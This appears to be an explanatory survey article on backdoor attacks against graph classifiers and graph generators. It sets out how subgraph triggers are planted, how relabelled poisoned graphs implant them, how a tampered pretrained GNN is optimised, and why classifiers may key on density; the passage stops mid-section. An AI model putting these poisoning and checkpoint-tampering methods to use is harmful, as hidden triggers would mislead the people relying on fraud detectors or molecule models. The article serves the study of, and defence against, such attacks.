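# Subgraph-trigger backdoors in graph classifiers and graph generators

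## Graph classifiers, graph generators and backdoors

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges between them. Molecules can be represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can payment networks, friendships on a social platform and function calls in a program. A graph classifier is a machine-learning model that takes in a whole graph and returns one label, such as "toxic" for a molecule or "fake" for the network of contacts around a social-media account. A graph generator learns from a collection of graphs and produces new ones that resemble them, which is useful in fields such as drug discovery.

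Graph classifiers and graph generators can both carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the trained model and that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. In most attacks on graph models the trigger is a subgraph, a few nodes connected in a particular way. A fraud detector with such a backdoor would catch ordinary fraud about as well as one without it, but would clear any account whose network contains the attacker's subgraph. It is less obvious what counts as a backdoor in a generator, because a generator doesn't predict a label that the attacker could change. The answer depends on how each kind of model represents graphs and learns from them.

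### Graphs as matrices

Formamide is a small molecule with one oxygen, one carbon and one nitrogen atom, plus three hydrogens that molecular graphs often leave out. Written as a matrix of edge types, it looks like this:

| | O | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| **O** | none | double | none |
| **C** | double | none | single |
| **N** | none | single | none |

Here "none" counts as an edge type. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (Wang, Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention for molecules, with node types such as C, N, F and O and four edge types: no bond, single, double and triple. Models compute with numbers, so each type becomes a row of zeros with a single 1. In the order C, N, F, O, carbon is (1,0,0,0), nitrogen (0,1,0,0) and oxygen (0,0,0,1). A graph with *n* nodes, *a* node types and *d* edge types is then an *n* × *a* matrix of nodes and an *n* × *n* × *d* array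 of edges. For formamide the sizes are 3 × 4 and 3 × 3 × 4. If only the presence of an edge matters, an adjacency matrix of ones and zeros is enough.

The order of the rows is arbitrary. Three atoms have six possible orders, and each gives a different array for the same molecule, so a sensible model has to treat all six alike. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* that nodes, unlike pixels, have no coordinates, and that the graphs one model handles can differ in size. An attacker therefore cannot place a trigger at a fixed position in a graph, as they could in the bottom right corner of an image.

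### From a graph to one label

The standard graph classifier is a graph neural network (GNN). It starts with one vector per node, usually the node's type or other features, and then repeatedly recomputes each node's vector from its own current vector and those of its neighbours. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one round as

$$h_v^{(k+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)}\,\phi\left(h_v^{(k)}, \{h_u^{(k)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

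where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\phi$ combines the vectors (by taking their mean or maximum, say), $W^{(k)}$ holds weights that the network learns, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function.

The effect of the rounds is easier to see in a simplified version that has no weights or non-linear function, ignores bond types, and uses addition for $\phi$. After one round, formamide's oxygen has the vector (1,0,0,1), which records one carbon and one oxygen. Carbon has (1,1,0,1) and nitrogen has (1,1,0,0). After a second round, oxygen has (2,1,0,2). Its second entry, which records nitrogen, is no longer zero, so information about the nitrogen has reached the oxygen even though no bond connects them. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) notes that, in general, a node influences others at most *K* edges away after *K*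 rounds.

The classifier must still give one answer for the whole graph, so a pooling step (also called a readout) merges the node vectors into a single vector, for example by summing them. In the toy version, the sum after two rounds is (7,5,0,5). The sum does not depend on the order of the atoms, and it has the same number of entries for a molecule of three atoms or thirty. Summing also discards most of the information about where a local arrangement sits in the graph, which plausibly helps a subgraph trigger work wherever the attacker puts it.

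A final layer turns the pooled vector into one probability per label, and the classifier returns the most probable label. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single graph is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. For each batch of graphs, the training procedure computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The procedure does not check whether the recorded label is right, so someone who can insert a subgraph into a training graph and set that graph's label can train the network to associate the two.

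### What a generator learns

A graph generator can be trained on graphs without labels. *From topology learning to graph generation* (Dong, Wai and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as learning a probability distribution from observed graphs and using it to produce new ones. There is no single correct output, and a good generator should produce graphs that differ from those it was trained on. The training signal is also spread over many more targets than in a classifier. In the generators that Wang and colleagues attack, the loss has a cross-entropy term for every node and every pair of nodes, so a ten-atom molecule contributes 10 node terms and 45 pair terms, where a classifier would have one label.

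Evdaimon, Nikolentzos and colleagues (2026), in *WL-SeqVAE*, sort graph generators into six families, or five if one counts flow matching as a kind of flow:

- Autoregressive models, such as GraphRNN, build a graph step by step, and each new node or edge depends on what is already there.
- Variational autoencoders, such as GraphVAE, compress each training graph into a vector and learn to decode vectors back into graphs, so that decoding a random vector gives a new graph.
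- Generative adversarial networks, such as MolGAN, train a generator against another network whose job is to tell generated graphs from real ones.
- Normalizing flows, such as GraphNVP, learn a reversible transformation between graphs and simple random noise, while flow matching learns a gradual movement from the noise to the graphs.
- Diffusion models, such as DiGress, corrupt training graphs with noise over many steps and train a network to undo the corruption, so that generation can start from pure noise.

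Diffusion has recently become the dominant approach to graph generation, according to Evdaimon and colleagues. Some diffusion models, such as DiGress, add noise by changing node and edge types directly. Latent diffusion models first encode the graph as a vector, then add noise to that vector.

Generators also differ in their input, which affects where an attacker can put the trigger. An unconditional generator starts from random noise only. A conditional generator also takes some guidance, such as a written description of the molecule the user wants. *BadGraph* (Ye, Chen and Dai, 2025) attacks a text-guided generator and puts the trigger in the description. The user of an unconditional generator types nothing, so the attacker has to put the trigger somewhere else.

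### Backdoors and how to measure them

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces tampering with training data to attacks in 2006 on software that learned to recognise computer worms. Backdoors of the kind covered here came later and began with images. In August 2017, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a road-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker was on it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary signs would have had no reason to reject it.

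In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (December 2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues got a similar result in face recognition without controlling the training process. They added around 50 doctored pictures to a training set of about 600,000, and the model then identified more than 90% of the faces carrying their pattern as the person they had chosen. A pair of reading glasses worn in front of a camera could serve as the trigger.

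A backdoor's target is the output the attacker wants from the model when the trigger is present. For a classifier this is a label, and for a generator it may be an invalid graph or a graph that contains a chosen subgraph. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Zhang and colleagues call it "poisoning intensity" and use 5% by default, which is about 49 of the 987 training graphs in their Twitter dataset. Chen and colleagues altered almost the same number of examples, but their dataset was so much larger that the rate was below 0.01%.

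The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials that give the attacker's target. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues plant the trigger in each test graph whose true label is not the target label, then count how many the model assigns to the target. Including graphs that already belong to the target class would inflate the rate, because a clean classifier would also assign those to the target. Clean classifiers also mislabel some of the remaining graphs. With no trigger or poisoning, Zhang and colleagues' classifiers gave the target label to 40% of such graphs in a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, 19% on Twitter and 25% in COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations. An ASR of 50% on the Bitcoin data would therefore be a weak result.

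For their text-guided generator, Ye and colleagues instead count the share of triggered descriptions for which the attack succeeds in producing a molecule that contains the chosen subgraph. A percentage under one definition is a poor guide to the percentage under the other.

An attacker also wants the backdoored model to appear normal. For classifiers, the usual check is clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on graphs without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues use that term only for a classifier that nobody has attacked. They call the same measurement on a backdoored classifier "backdoor accuracy", which is easy to misread as a measure of the attack's success. Xi and colleagues report the difference between the two classifiers' accuracy on trigger-free graphs as the clean accuracy drop. Generators have no accuracy in this sense, so researchers compare the quality of untriggered output, such as the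 share of generated molecules that are chemically valid.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which NIST defines as inputs that an attacker has modified, often very slightly, to change how a model classifies them. The attacker typically takes an honestly trained model and computes a modification for one particular input. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is inserted by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues add that adversarial examples for graph classifiers need a different optimised change for each graph and have limited success when the attacker does not know the model. A backdoor attacker can use the same subgraph as the trigger in many graphs.

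Whether the attacker interfered with the model before or during training is a more reliable test for a backdoor than whether the same change works on many inputs. Researchers have found single adversarial perturbations that fool an untampered image classifier on most pictures, and Xi and colleagues' backdoor attack adapts its trigger to each graph.

### What the attacker controls

How alarming an attack is depends largely on what the attacker must be able to do. The weakest attacker considered here can only alter training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine a classifier whose developers crowdsource their training graphs, so that malicious users can contribute poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues consider an insider on a data-collection team, and Ye and colleagues consider someone who publishes a poisoned dataset for others to download. None of these attackers needs to know what model the victim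 will train, but they do need to get the trigger into the model's input later. A fraudster can plausibly do this, because whoever runs a fake account has some say over which accounts it follows. It also matters whether the attacker can change labels. A clean-label attack plants triggers but leaves every label correct.

A stronger attacker controls the training or releases a pretrained model that others build on. Gu and colleagues describe one user who hands training to a cloud provider and another who downloads a model from an online repository. In either case, the attacker may alter the loss function or even set the weights by hand, as long as the model passes the user's accuracy test. Xi and colleagues adapt the download scenario to GNNs. Their attacker releases a tampered GNN, and the user adds a classifier and continues training. The attacker doesn't know which classifier the user chose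 or how that training went, and needs only a small sample of data from the user's task, often 1%. Reuse of pretrained models was already common in 2016, when more than 13.7% of machine-learning repositories on GitHub used at least one, according to an estimate Xi and colleagues cite.

Papers sometimes mix the two settings. Ye and colleagues present their attack as needing only the data, but they also describe an attacker who trains the model privately and then releases it. They argue that a high poisoning rate is safe for the attacker because users never see the training set. This argument holds for a released model but not for a released dataset, which anyone can inspect.

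The strongest attacker also controls the generator's starting noise. This setting comes from work on image models by Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. They altered both the training data and the diffusion process so that the model produced one fixed target picture when a trigger pattern was added to the starting noise, and ordinary pictures otherwise. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to graphs. Their attacker fine-tunes a public checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) and can also manipulate the starting noise.

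The checkpoint part of this is realistic. The noise part is harder to imagine, because the noise normally comes from a random number generator on the user's own machine. NIST does list the random number generator among the source code that an attacker might modify, and a company that runs the graph generator as an online service would control the noise. But an attacker in that position could arguably just return a bad graph.

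Many papers instead sort attackers by their knowledge of the model, into white-box (full), grey-box (partial) and black-box (little or none). These categories only loosely match the settings above. Yang and colleagues count releasing a backdoored model as white-box, but Xi and colleagues' attacker releases one without knowing anything about the classifier that the user will add.

### The first attacks on graph models

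Before 2020, research on attacking GNNs mostly targeted models that label single nodes in one large graph, and the attacks on whole-graph classifiers used adversarial examples. In June 2020, two groups independently posted backdoor attacks on GNNs, and each described its own as the first. Yang and colleagues treat both as founding papers in their survey.

In Xi and colleagues' attack on graph classifiers, the attacker tampers with a pretrained model and trains a separate network to shape the trigger for each graph. Zhang and colleagues' attacker needs access only to the training data and its labels, and uses a randomly generated subgraph as the trigger. Attacks on graph generators appeared several years later. Wang and colleagues describe their 2025 paper as the first study of backdoors in graph diffusion models, and that October Ye and colleagues made the same claim for text-guided graph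 generators.

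## How relabelled graphs with a planted subgraph implant a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues' attack on graph classifiers needs only the training graphs and their labels, and involves no optimisation. Later papers often use it as a baseline for their own attacks, and its simplicity makes it fairly easy to see how the poisoned data affects training.

### Planting the trigger

The attacker first chooses the trigger's size $t$, which is its number of nodes, and its density $\rho$, which is the share of its node pairs that have an edge. A trigger with $e$ edges has density

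$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

Zhang and colleagues generate the trigger with the Erdős–Rényi model, which connects each pair of nodes independently with probability $\rho$, so the trigger has density $\rho$ only on average. A complete subgraph, with an edge between every pair, would be simpler, but a defender could search for one. Zhang and colleagues also want the trigger to be rare in clean graphs, so that the classifier associates the target label mainly with the trigger.

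To plant the trigger in a graph, the attacker picks $t$ of the graph's nodes uniformly at random, matches them at random to the trigger's nodes, and replaces all edges among them with the trigger's edges. Edges from these nodes to the rest of the graph stay the same, and so does the number of nodes. If the graph has fewer than $t$ nodes, the trigger replaces the whole graph. The attacker then changes the graph's label to the target label, and the victim trains the classifier as usual. Later, the attacker plants the same trigger in any graph they want the classifier to get wrong.

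Each graph in the Twitter data is the ego network of one account, which consists of the account, its followers and the accounts it follows, with edges between accounts that follow each other. Label 0 means fake and label 1 means genuine, and the attacker's target is label 1. The graphs have 63.1 nodes on average, and the default trigger size is 20% of that, rounded up to 13 nodes. Those nodes form 78 pairs, about 62 of which have an edge at the default density of 0.8.

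A graph of 63 nodes has 1,953 node pairs, and the trigger covers 78 of them, or 4%. Many of those pairs already match the trigger. The average density of the Twitter graphs is 0.523, so in a typical graph the attacker adds about 30 edges, deletes about 8 and leaves the other 40 pairs unchanged. This changes just under 2% of the graph's node pairs and raises the total number of edges from roughly 1,020 to 1,040.

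At the default poisoning rate, the attacker poisons about 49 of the Twitter graphs but changes only about half that many labels. Zhang and colleagues sample the graphs to poison from the whole training set, and 498 of the 987 already have label 1. Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, spell this out in their description of the scheme: graphs already in the target class receive the trigger and keep their labels. On Twitter, then, about 24 fake accounts end up in the training data as genuine. The same arithmetic for all three datasets gives:

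| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | 438 | 987 | 3,321 |
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Node pairs in the trigger | 3 | 78 | 105 |
| Poisoned graphs (about) | 22 | 49 | 166 |
| Changed labels (about) | 11 | 24 | 87 |

The Bitcoin trigger has only three nodes. At a density of 0.8, the Erdős–Rényi model connects them in a triangle about half the time and otherwise usually in a path. Neither shape is likely to be rare. In an ego network of transactions, the central transaction forms a path with any two of its neighbours.

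### How well the attack works

Most of the experiments use the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* In each round, GIN sums the vectors of a node's neighbours, adds a weighted copy of the node's own vector and passes the result through a small neural network. Zhang and colleagues give each node one input feature, its degree (number of edges), so all the information in the input comes from the graph's structure.

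Zhang and colleagues' attack success rate was 0.78 on Bitcoin, 0.82 on Twitter and 0.75 on COLLAB. Clean classifiers gave the target label to graphs without a trigger 38, 63 and 50 percentage points less often. Accuracy on graphs without a trigger fell from 0.73 to 0.70 on Bitcoin, from 0.71 to 0.69 on Twitter and from 0.78 to 0.75 on COLLAB. The attack success rate rose with trigger size, trigger density and the poisoning rate. It reached 0.90 on Twitter when the trigger was 30% of the average graph size.

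Two other GNNs, SAGPool and HGP-SL, were about as vulnerable. On Twitter the attack succeeded at a rate of 0.81 against SAGPool and 0.84 against HGP-SL, even though both shrink the graph in stages by keeping only some of its nodes, which could discard parts of the trigger.

These classifiers were weak even before the attack. The Twitter test set is balanced, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and GIN's 0.71 is short of what a platform would want from a fake-account detector. Weak classifiers might be easier to mislead, but similar attacks also work on stronger ones. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits, where each image was converted into a graph of about 75 nodes. The classifier's accuracy was 90.6% before the attack and 90.5% after it, and each of three triggers produced its own target label in more than 99.8% of trials. Unlike Zhang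 and colleagues' method, theirs attaches the trigger to the graph as new nodes and overwrites nothing.

### Why training associates the trigger with the label

The victim in this attack does nothing unusual. In the general scheme that Yang and colleagues set out, training minimises a single loss over the mixed dataset. With the clean and poisoned graphs written separately, that loss is

$$\sum_{(G,\,y)\,\in\,D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(G),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{G\,\in\,D_{\text{poisoned}}} L\big(f_\theta(G \oplus T),\,y_t\big)$$

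where $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $G \oplus T$ is a graph with the trigger planted in it and $y_t$ is the target label. The second sum is small when the classifier gives the target label to triggered graphs. The first is small when it classifies clean graphs correctly. A classifier that responds to the trigger can do both.

A toy calculation with the Twitter numbers shows why training tends to find this solution. Suppose the classifier already gives each fake account a 0.2 probability of being genuine and each genuine account a 0.8 probability. The 24 fakes relabelled "genuine" then have a loss of 1.61 each. If the classifier adds 3 to the log-odds of "genuine" whenever the trigger is present, the probability for these fakes rises to 0.83 and their loss falls to 0.18. The loss on the 938 clean graphs doesn't change, because they don't contain the trigger.

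The classifier could instead add 3 to the log-odds of every graph. This would help the relabelled fakes just as much, but 465 other fake accounts still have their correct label, and the loss on each of them would rise from 0.22 to 1.80. Their total loss would rise by about 730, while the total loss on all the other graphs would fall by only about 140. Raising the log-odds for some broad group of fakes would have the same problem on a smaller scale. The relabelled graphs differ from one another in most ways, and apart from the trigger, most of what they have in common is also found in correctly labelled fakes.

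The clean graphs therefore help the attacker. If every training graph contained the trigger and had label 1, the classifier could learn to output 1 for every input. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a version of this effect in language models and an image classifier. A small set of poisoned examples could fail to produce a backdoor by itself, yet produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples that had the same task and format. Their explanation is that the clean examples clarify which feature of the poisoned examples goes with the unusual behaviour.

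The classifier must have learned something that triggered graphs have in common, because Zhang and colleagues measured the attack's success on test graphs it had never seen. Training could also lower the loss by memorising the 24 relabelled graphs one by one, but that would not help with new graphs. GIN probably has the capacity to memorise them, since Xu and colleagues found that it fits its training data almost perfectly.

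Alrahis and Sinanoglu built by hand the kind of rule that a classifier learns from poisoned data. Their aim was to hide hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit design, from a GNN that looks for them. They trained one network normally to detect Trojans and a second to detect the trigger, then combined the outputs so that the system reports a Trojan only if the first network finds one and the second finds no trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, a single network has to learn an equivalent rule from a few dozen examples.

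*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory of why so few poisoned examples are enough. It analyses a very small model with two classes of data points. The attacker moves a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the trigger) and relabels them. For a linear classifier, the trigger strength $\alpha$ needed for a given success rate grows in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$ as $\pi$ shrinks. If the classifier also has a quadratic feature that has adapted to the trigger, the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples would need a trigger ten times as strong in the linear case, but only about three times as strong with the quadratic feature. The feature learning that makes neural networks useful therefore also makes them easier to backdoor. The theory concerns vectors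 of fixed length and has not been worked out for graphs, though it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a larger trigger and a higher poisoning rate both help the attack.

It is less clear when during training a graph classifier learns the trigger. Image classifiers usually learn it early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, for nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). But *BackdoorBench* (2024) found exceptions for BadNets, an attack that stamps a fixed patch on each picture. The loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the backdoor eventually worked well. BadNets is probably the image attack most similar to planting a subgraph, so we can't assume that graph classifiers learn the trigger early.

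According to *No Matter What You Do* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors from GNNs, a backdoored GNN takes a shortcut and computes very similar vectors for any inputs that contain the trigger. One would expect this if a single shared feature outweighed everything else in the graph.

### What the altered labels contribute

Planting a trigger changes the graph as well as its label, and even a clean classifier can misclassify a changed graph. Zhang and colleagues separated some of these effects by planting the trigger only in training graphs, only in test graphs, or in both. The table gives the share of test graphs from outside the target class that received the target label.

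| Trigger planted in | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The test-only row is a better baseline than the row with no trigger, because it shows how a clean classifier responds to the same altered graphs. Only the Twitter result is close to a pure backdoor, with poisoned training accounting for 58 of the 63 points that the attack gains. On COLLAB, a clean classifier already gives the target label to more than half of the triggered graphs, and poisoned training adds only 23 of the 50 points gained. On Bitcoin, it adds 27 of 38.

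Zhang and colleagues explain the test-only effect as a loss of accuracy. Overwriting part of a graph makes it harder to classify, and on COLLAB the mistakes tend towards label 1, the target, because it has the most training graphs. A dense patch may also make a graph look more like the target class. In Seddik and Seddik's model, if the trigger points in the same direction as the difference between the classes, it will work even on a model trained without poisoning, though they do not count this as a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' control can't distinguish between the two explanations.

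In the training-only row, the backdoored Twitter classifier accepted 28% of fake accounts that had no trigger, up from 19% for the clean classifier. Overall accuracy fell by only about two points because the backdoored classifier also accepted more genuine accounts. The published figures imply that its accuracy on genuine accounts rose from about 0.61 to between 0.62 and 0.66 (the paper gives slightly different overall accuracies in different places). Seddik and Seddik derive the same pattern in their model, where a small amount of poisoning shifts accuracy on the two classes by opposite amounts, so the average barely changes. A buyer who checked the error rate of each class separately would be more likely to notice something wrong, although a shift of this size could also have innocent causes.

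None of these controls completely isolates the effect of changing the labels. A control that did would need a training set with triggers in both classes and every label left correct. The trigger would then be about as common among fake accounts as among genuine ones, so a classifier would gain nothing by using it. The altered labels make the trigger informative because all 49 triggered graphs in the Twitter training set have label 1, compared with about half of the others.

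Each relabelled graph also has a stronger effect on training than a triggered graph that was genuine all along. With cross-entropy loss, the push that a graph with label 1 exerts on the log-odds is one minus the probability the classifier already gives to that label. In the toy calculation, this push is 0.8 for each relabelled fake and 0.2 for each genuine account, so the 24 relabelled graphs supply nearly four-fifths of the initial push towards using the trigger. Clean-label attacks have no relabelled graphs, so they need another way to get the classifier to learn the trigger.

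### What the classifier recognises

The classifier may not be learning to recognise a particular subgraph, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as associating the target label with the trigger. In one experiment on the Twitter dataset, they replaced the fixed trigger with a new one of the same size and density for each poisoned training graph and each test graph. The success rate was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the fixed trigger, a difference of two or three of the 245 test graphs.

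They suggest that the random triggers may be isomorphic, meaning that they are the same graph with the nodes in a different order, but this is very unlikely for triggers of this size. Two independent draws agree on any given node pair with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and on all 78 pairs with probability $0.68^{78}$. Multiplying by the 13! ways of matching the nodes gives a chance of at most about 0.0005 that two triggers are isomorphic. The classifier in this experiment therefore had no single shape to learn, and giving it one by fixing the trigger made almost no difference.

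#### The limits of message passing

The design of GNNs gives another reason to doubt that they recognise exact shapes. Xu and colleagues compare them with the Weisfeiler–Leman (WL) test, an old procedure for checking whether two graphs might be the same. The test works as follows:

1. Give every node the same label, or a label based on its features.
2. Replace each node's label with a new one that encodes its old label and the collection of its neighbours' labels.
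3. Repeat, and compare the two graphs after each round. If the counts of labels ever differ, the graphs are different.

A GNN does something very similar with vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that no message-passing GNN, the standard kind, can tell apart two graphs that the WL test cannot, and that GIN can reach this limit.

The test fails on some simple cases, such as distinguishing a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all the labels stay identical in every round. A GNN with degree as its only node feature must therefore give both graphs the same output, even though only one of them contains triangles.

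In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) prove a much more general result about induced subgraphs, where both the edges and the missing edges must match the pattern. A planted trigger is an induced subgraph because the attacker overwrites both. For any connected pattern of three or more nodes, Chen and colleagues construct two graphs that no message-passing GNN can tell apart, although only one contains the pattern. Such a network can count stars, in which one central node connects to several others, if extra edges among those other nodes are allowed, because the number of stars then follows from the degrees. A node with five neighbours, for example, is the centre of ten three-pointed stars.

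Their experiments show the same contrast. They trained networks to count patterns in random graphs and measured the squared error as a share of the variance in the true counts. For three-pointed stars, GIN's error was about 0.0002. For triangles it was 0.12, and it rose to 0.47 on random graphs in which every node has the same degree. The lower error on the first kind of graph probably means GIN was estimating the number of triangles from something related, such as the number of edges.

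More powerful versions of the WL test label groups of nodes rather than single nodes. *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) notes that models equivalent to one such version, 3-WL, can count every induced pattern of up to three nodes. More generally, Chen and colleagues show that working with groups of $k$ nodes is enough to count any pattern of up to $k$ nodes. For a 13-node trigger in a 63-node graph, that would mean labelling about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ ordered groups. It might be possible to find one particular trigger with less computation, but GIN has no built-in way to do so.

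These theorems are worst-case results. As Chen and colleagues point out, the WL test distinguishes almost all pairs of different graphs. The theorems therefore don't rule out GIN learning to recognise one particular trigger in the Twitter data, but they make it less likely that training would find such a rule if an easier one were available.

#### Density as the likely cue

Local density is a plausible candidate for that easier rule. On average, the trigger raises the density among its 13 nodes from about 0.52 to 0.8. A node in the trigger gains three or four edges, and its neighbours there gain about as many, so the change raises node degrees and spreads through message passing. Every random trigger has this effect, whatever its exact shape.

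Several of Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this. In one experiment they deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their average density between 0.1 and 0.5, and used a trigger of density 0.3. The attack's success rate tended to fall as the graphs became denser, with an additional dip where their density matched the trigger's. They conclude that a GNN is worse at distinguishing a trigger from other subgraphs when they have the same density.

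When the trigger was planted on the most densely connected nodes of each graph instead of on random ones, the success rate on Twitter fell from 0.82 to 0.28, which is no better than leaving the trigger out of the test graphs. A trigger of density 0.8 presumably does not stand out in an already dense part of the graph.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the Erdős–Rényi trigger with two that look more like parts of real networks. The small-world model starts from a ring of nodes and rewires some of the edges. The preferential-attachment model adds new nodes that tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges. At a trigger density of 0.4, the Erdős–Rényi trigger had the highest success rate. The researchers suspect the realistic triggers did worse because they resemble subgraphs of the clean graphs.

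Density may also explain part of this result. The paper's formula for preferential attachment rounds up, giving a 13-node trigger 36 edges and a density of 0.46. The Erdős–Rényi trigger averages about 31 edges, so the preferential-attachment trigger was closer to the Twitter graphs in density as well as in shape.

These results suggest that the Twitter classifier learned a statistic such as local density rather than one exact subgraph. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and some of their results don't fit it well. Planting the trigger on the nodes with the lowest degrees should make the change in density more noticeable, but on Twitter it lowered the success rate to 0.55. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, planting it on the densest nodes worked as well as planting it on random ones.

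#### Evidence for something finer than density

Khan and colleagues' results show that density can't be the whole explanation in general. They planted three random triggers of equal size and density in two datasets of Reddit discussions and gave each trigger its own target label. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the only node feature was the degree. A classifier that responded to density alone could not have told the triggers apart, yet each trigger produced the right label in at least 96% of trials. (They planted triggers in all test graphs, including those already in the target class, which inflates the rates a little.)

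This doesn't require the classifier to recognise shapes either. In the larger dataset, each trigger has about 39 nodes and 148 edges, and two random draws will differ in their number of edges and in their degrees. A message-passing GNN can use these differences. Khan and colleagues preserve them by attaching the trigger as new nodes with a single edge to the rest of the graph, so nearly all the degrees inside the trigger are the same in every graph. With overwriting, each trigger node also keeps its outside edges. In the Twitter example, a trigger node has about 10 edges inside the trigger and 26 outside it, and the outside edges vary from graph to graph.

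When Khan and colleagues planted their Reddit triggers by overwriting, the success rates were between 37% and 87%. Overwriting may blur the pattern of degrees that identifies each trigger and leave mainly the change in density, which would be enough for one target label but not for three. Khan and colleagues instead attribute the difference to interference between the triggers and damage to the original graphs.

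*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) applies GNNExplainer, a tool for finding the nodes and edges that matter most to a GNN's prediction, to backdoored classifiers. In an example from MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the tool picked out only trigger nodes and kept all six of the trigger's edges. In an example from DBLP, a dataset of computer science publications, it kept all the trigger's nodes but missed most of its edges. The DBLP result is what one might expect from a classifier that responds to node degrees, while the MUTAG result looks more like recognition of a specific subgraph. But these are single examples, and the tool's own errors could account for the difference.

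A more direct test would be to train a classifier with one fixed trigger and then try different triggers on it. If a new random subgraph of the same density worked as well as the original, the exact shape could not matter much. One could then rearrange the original trigger's edges while keeping every node's degree the same. If the success rate fell sharply, the classifier must be using more than density and degrees.

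## How the trigger's shape and position are chosen

The random subgraph that Zhang and colleagues use takes almost no computation to make, but it has weaknesses that later attacks are designed to fix. It works on only about four graphs in five. It has the same shape in every graph, so a defender who finds it once can search for it everywhere. Its position is also random, so it may overwrite something important, and it ignores node features such as atom type.

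### A trigger tailored to each graph

In Xi and colleagues' Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), the attacker releases a tampered pretrained GNN, and a user adds a classifier and trains the combination for their own task. The attacker changes only the GNN's weights, because a user could spot a change to the architecture by checking the model's specification.

The attacker can't compute an ordinary classification loss, because the user's classifier doesn't exist yet. GTA works instead with the graph's embedding, which is the pooled vector that the GNN produces for the whole graph. If triggered graphs have embeddings close to those of ordinary graphs in the target class, almost any classifier that recognises the target class should put them in it. Clean graphs should keep the embeddings they had before. This gives two losses:

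$$\ell_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{G,\,G'}\,\big\lVert f_\theta(G \oplus T) - f_\theta(G')\big\rVert_2 \qquad\quad \ell_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{G}\,\big\lVert f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_0}(G)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original GNN, $f_\theta$ is the altered one, and $G \oplus T$ is the graph $G$ with the trigger $T$ planted in it. In the attack loss, $G$ is a graph from outside the target class and $G'$ is a graph from inside it. In the retention loss, $G$ is any graph in the attacker's small sample of data from the user's task.

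The best trigger depends on the GNN's weights, and the best weights depend on the trigger. Xi and colleagues treat this as a two-level optimisation, with the trigger on the upper level and the weights on the lower one. Retraining the GNN after every small change to the trigger would take too long, so they alternate between three steps:

1. Adjust the GNN's weights to lower the retention loss.
2. Adjust the trigger to lower the attack loss, computed as if the GNN had already taken one more training step.
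3. For each graph outside the target class, choose again which part of it the trigger will replace.

About every 20 rounds, they swap the approximate GNN for one trained thoroughly with the current trigger.

Taken literally, these steps would not implant a backdoor. The retention loss as published doesn't depend on the trigger and is zero for the original GNN, so if training starts from that GNN, step 1 leaves the weights unchanged. The paper also describes a GNN trained for the current trigger, so the real training procedure presumably includes triggered graphs. This matters for interpreting the results, because a trigger optimised against an unaltered GNN would be an adversarial example. Testing the same triggers on the original GNN would be a useful control, but the paper's tables of attack results don't include one.

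#### How the trigger adapts

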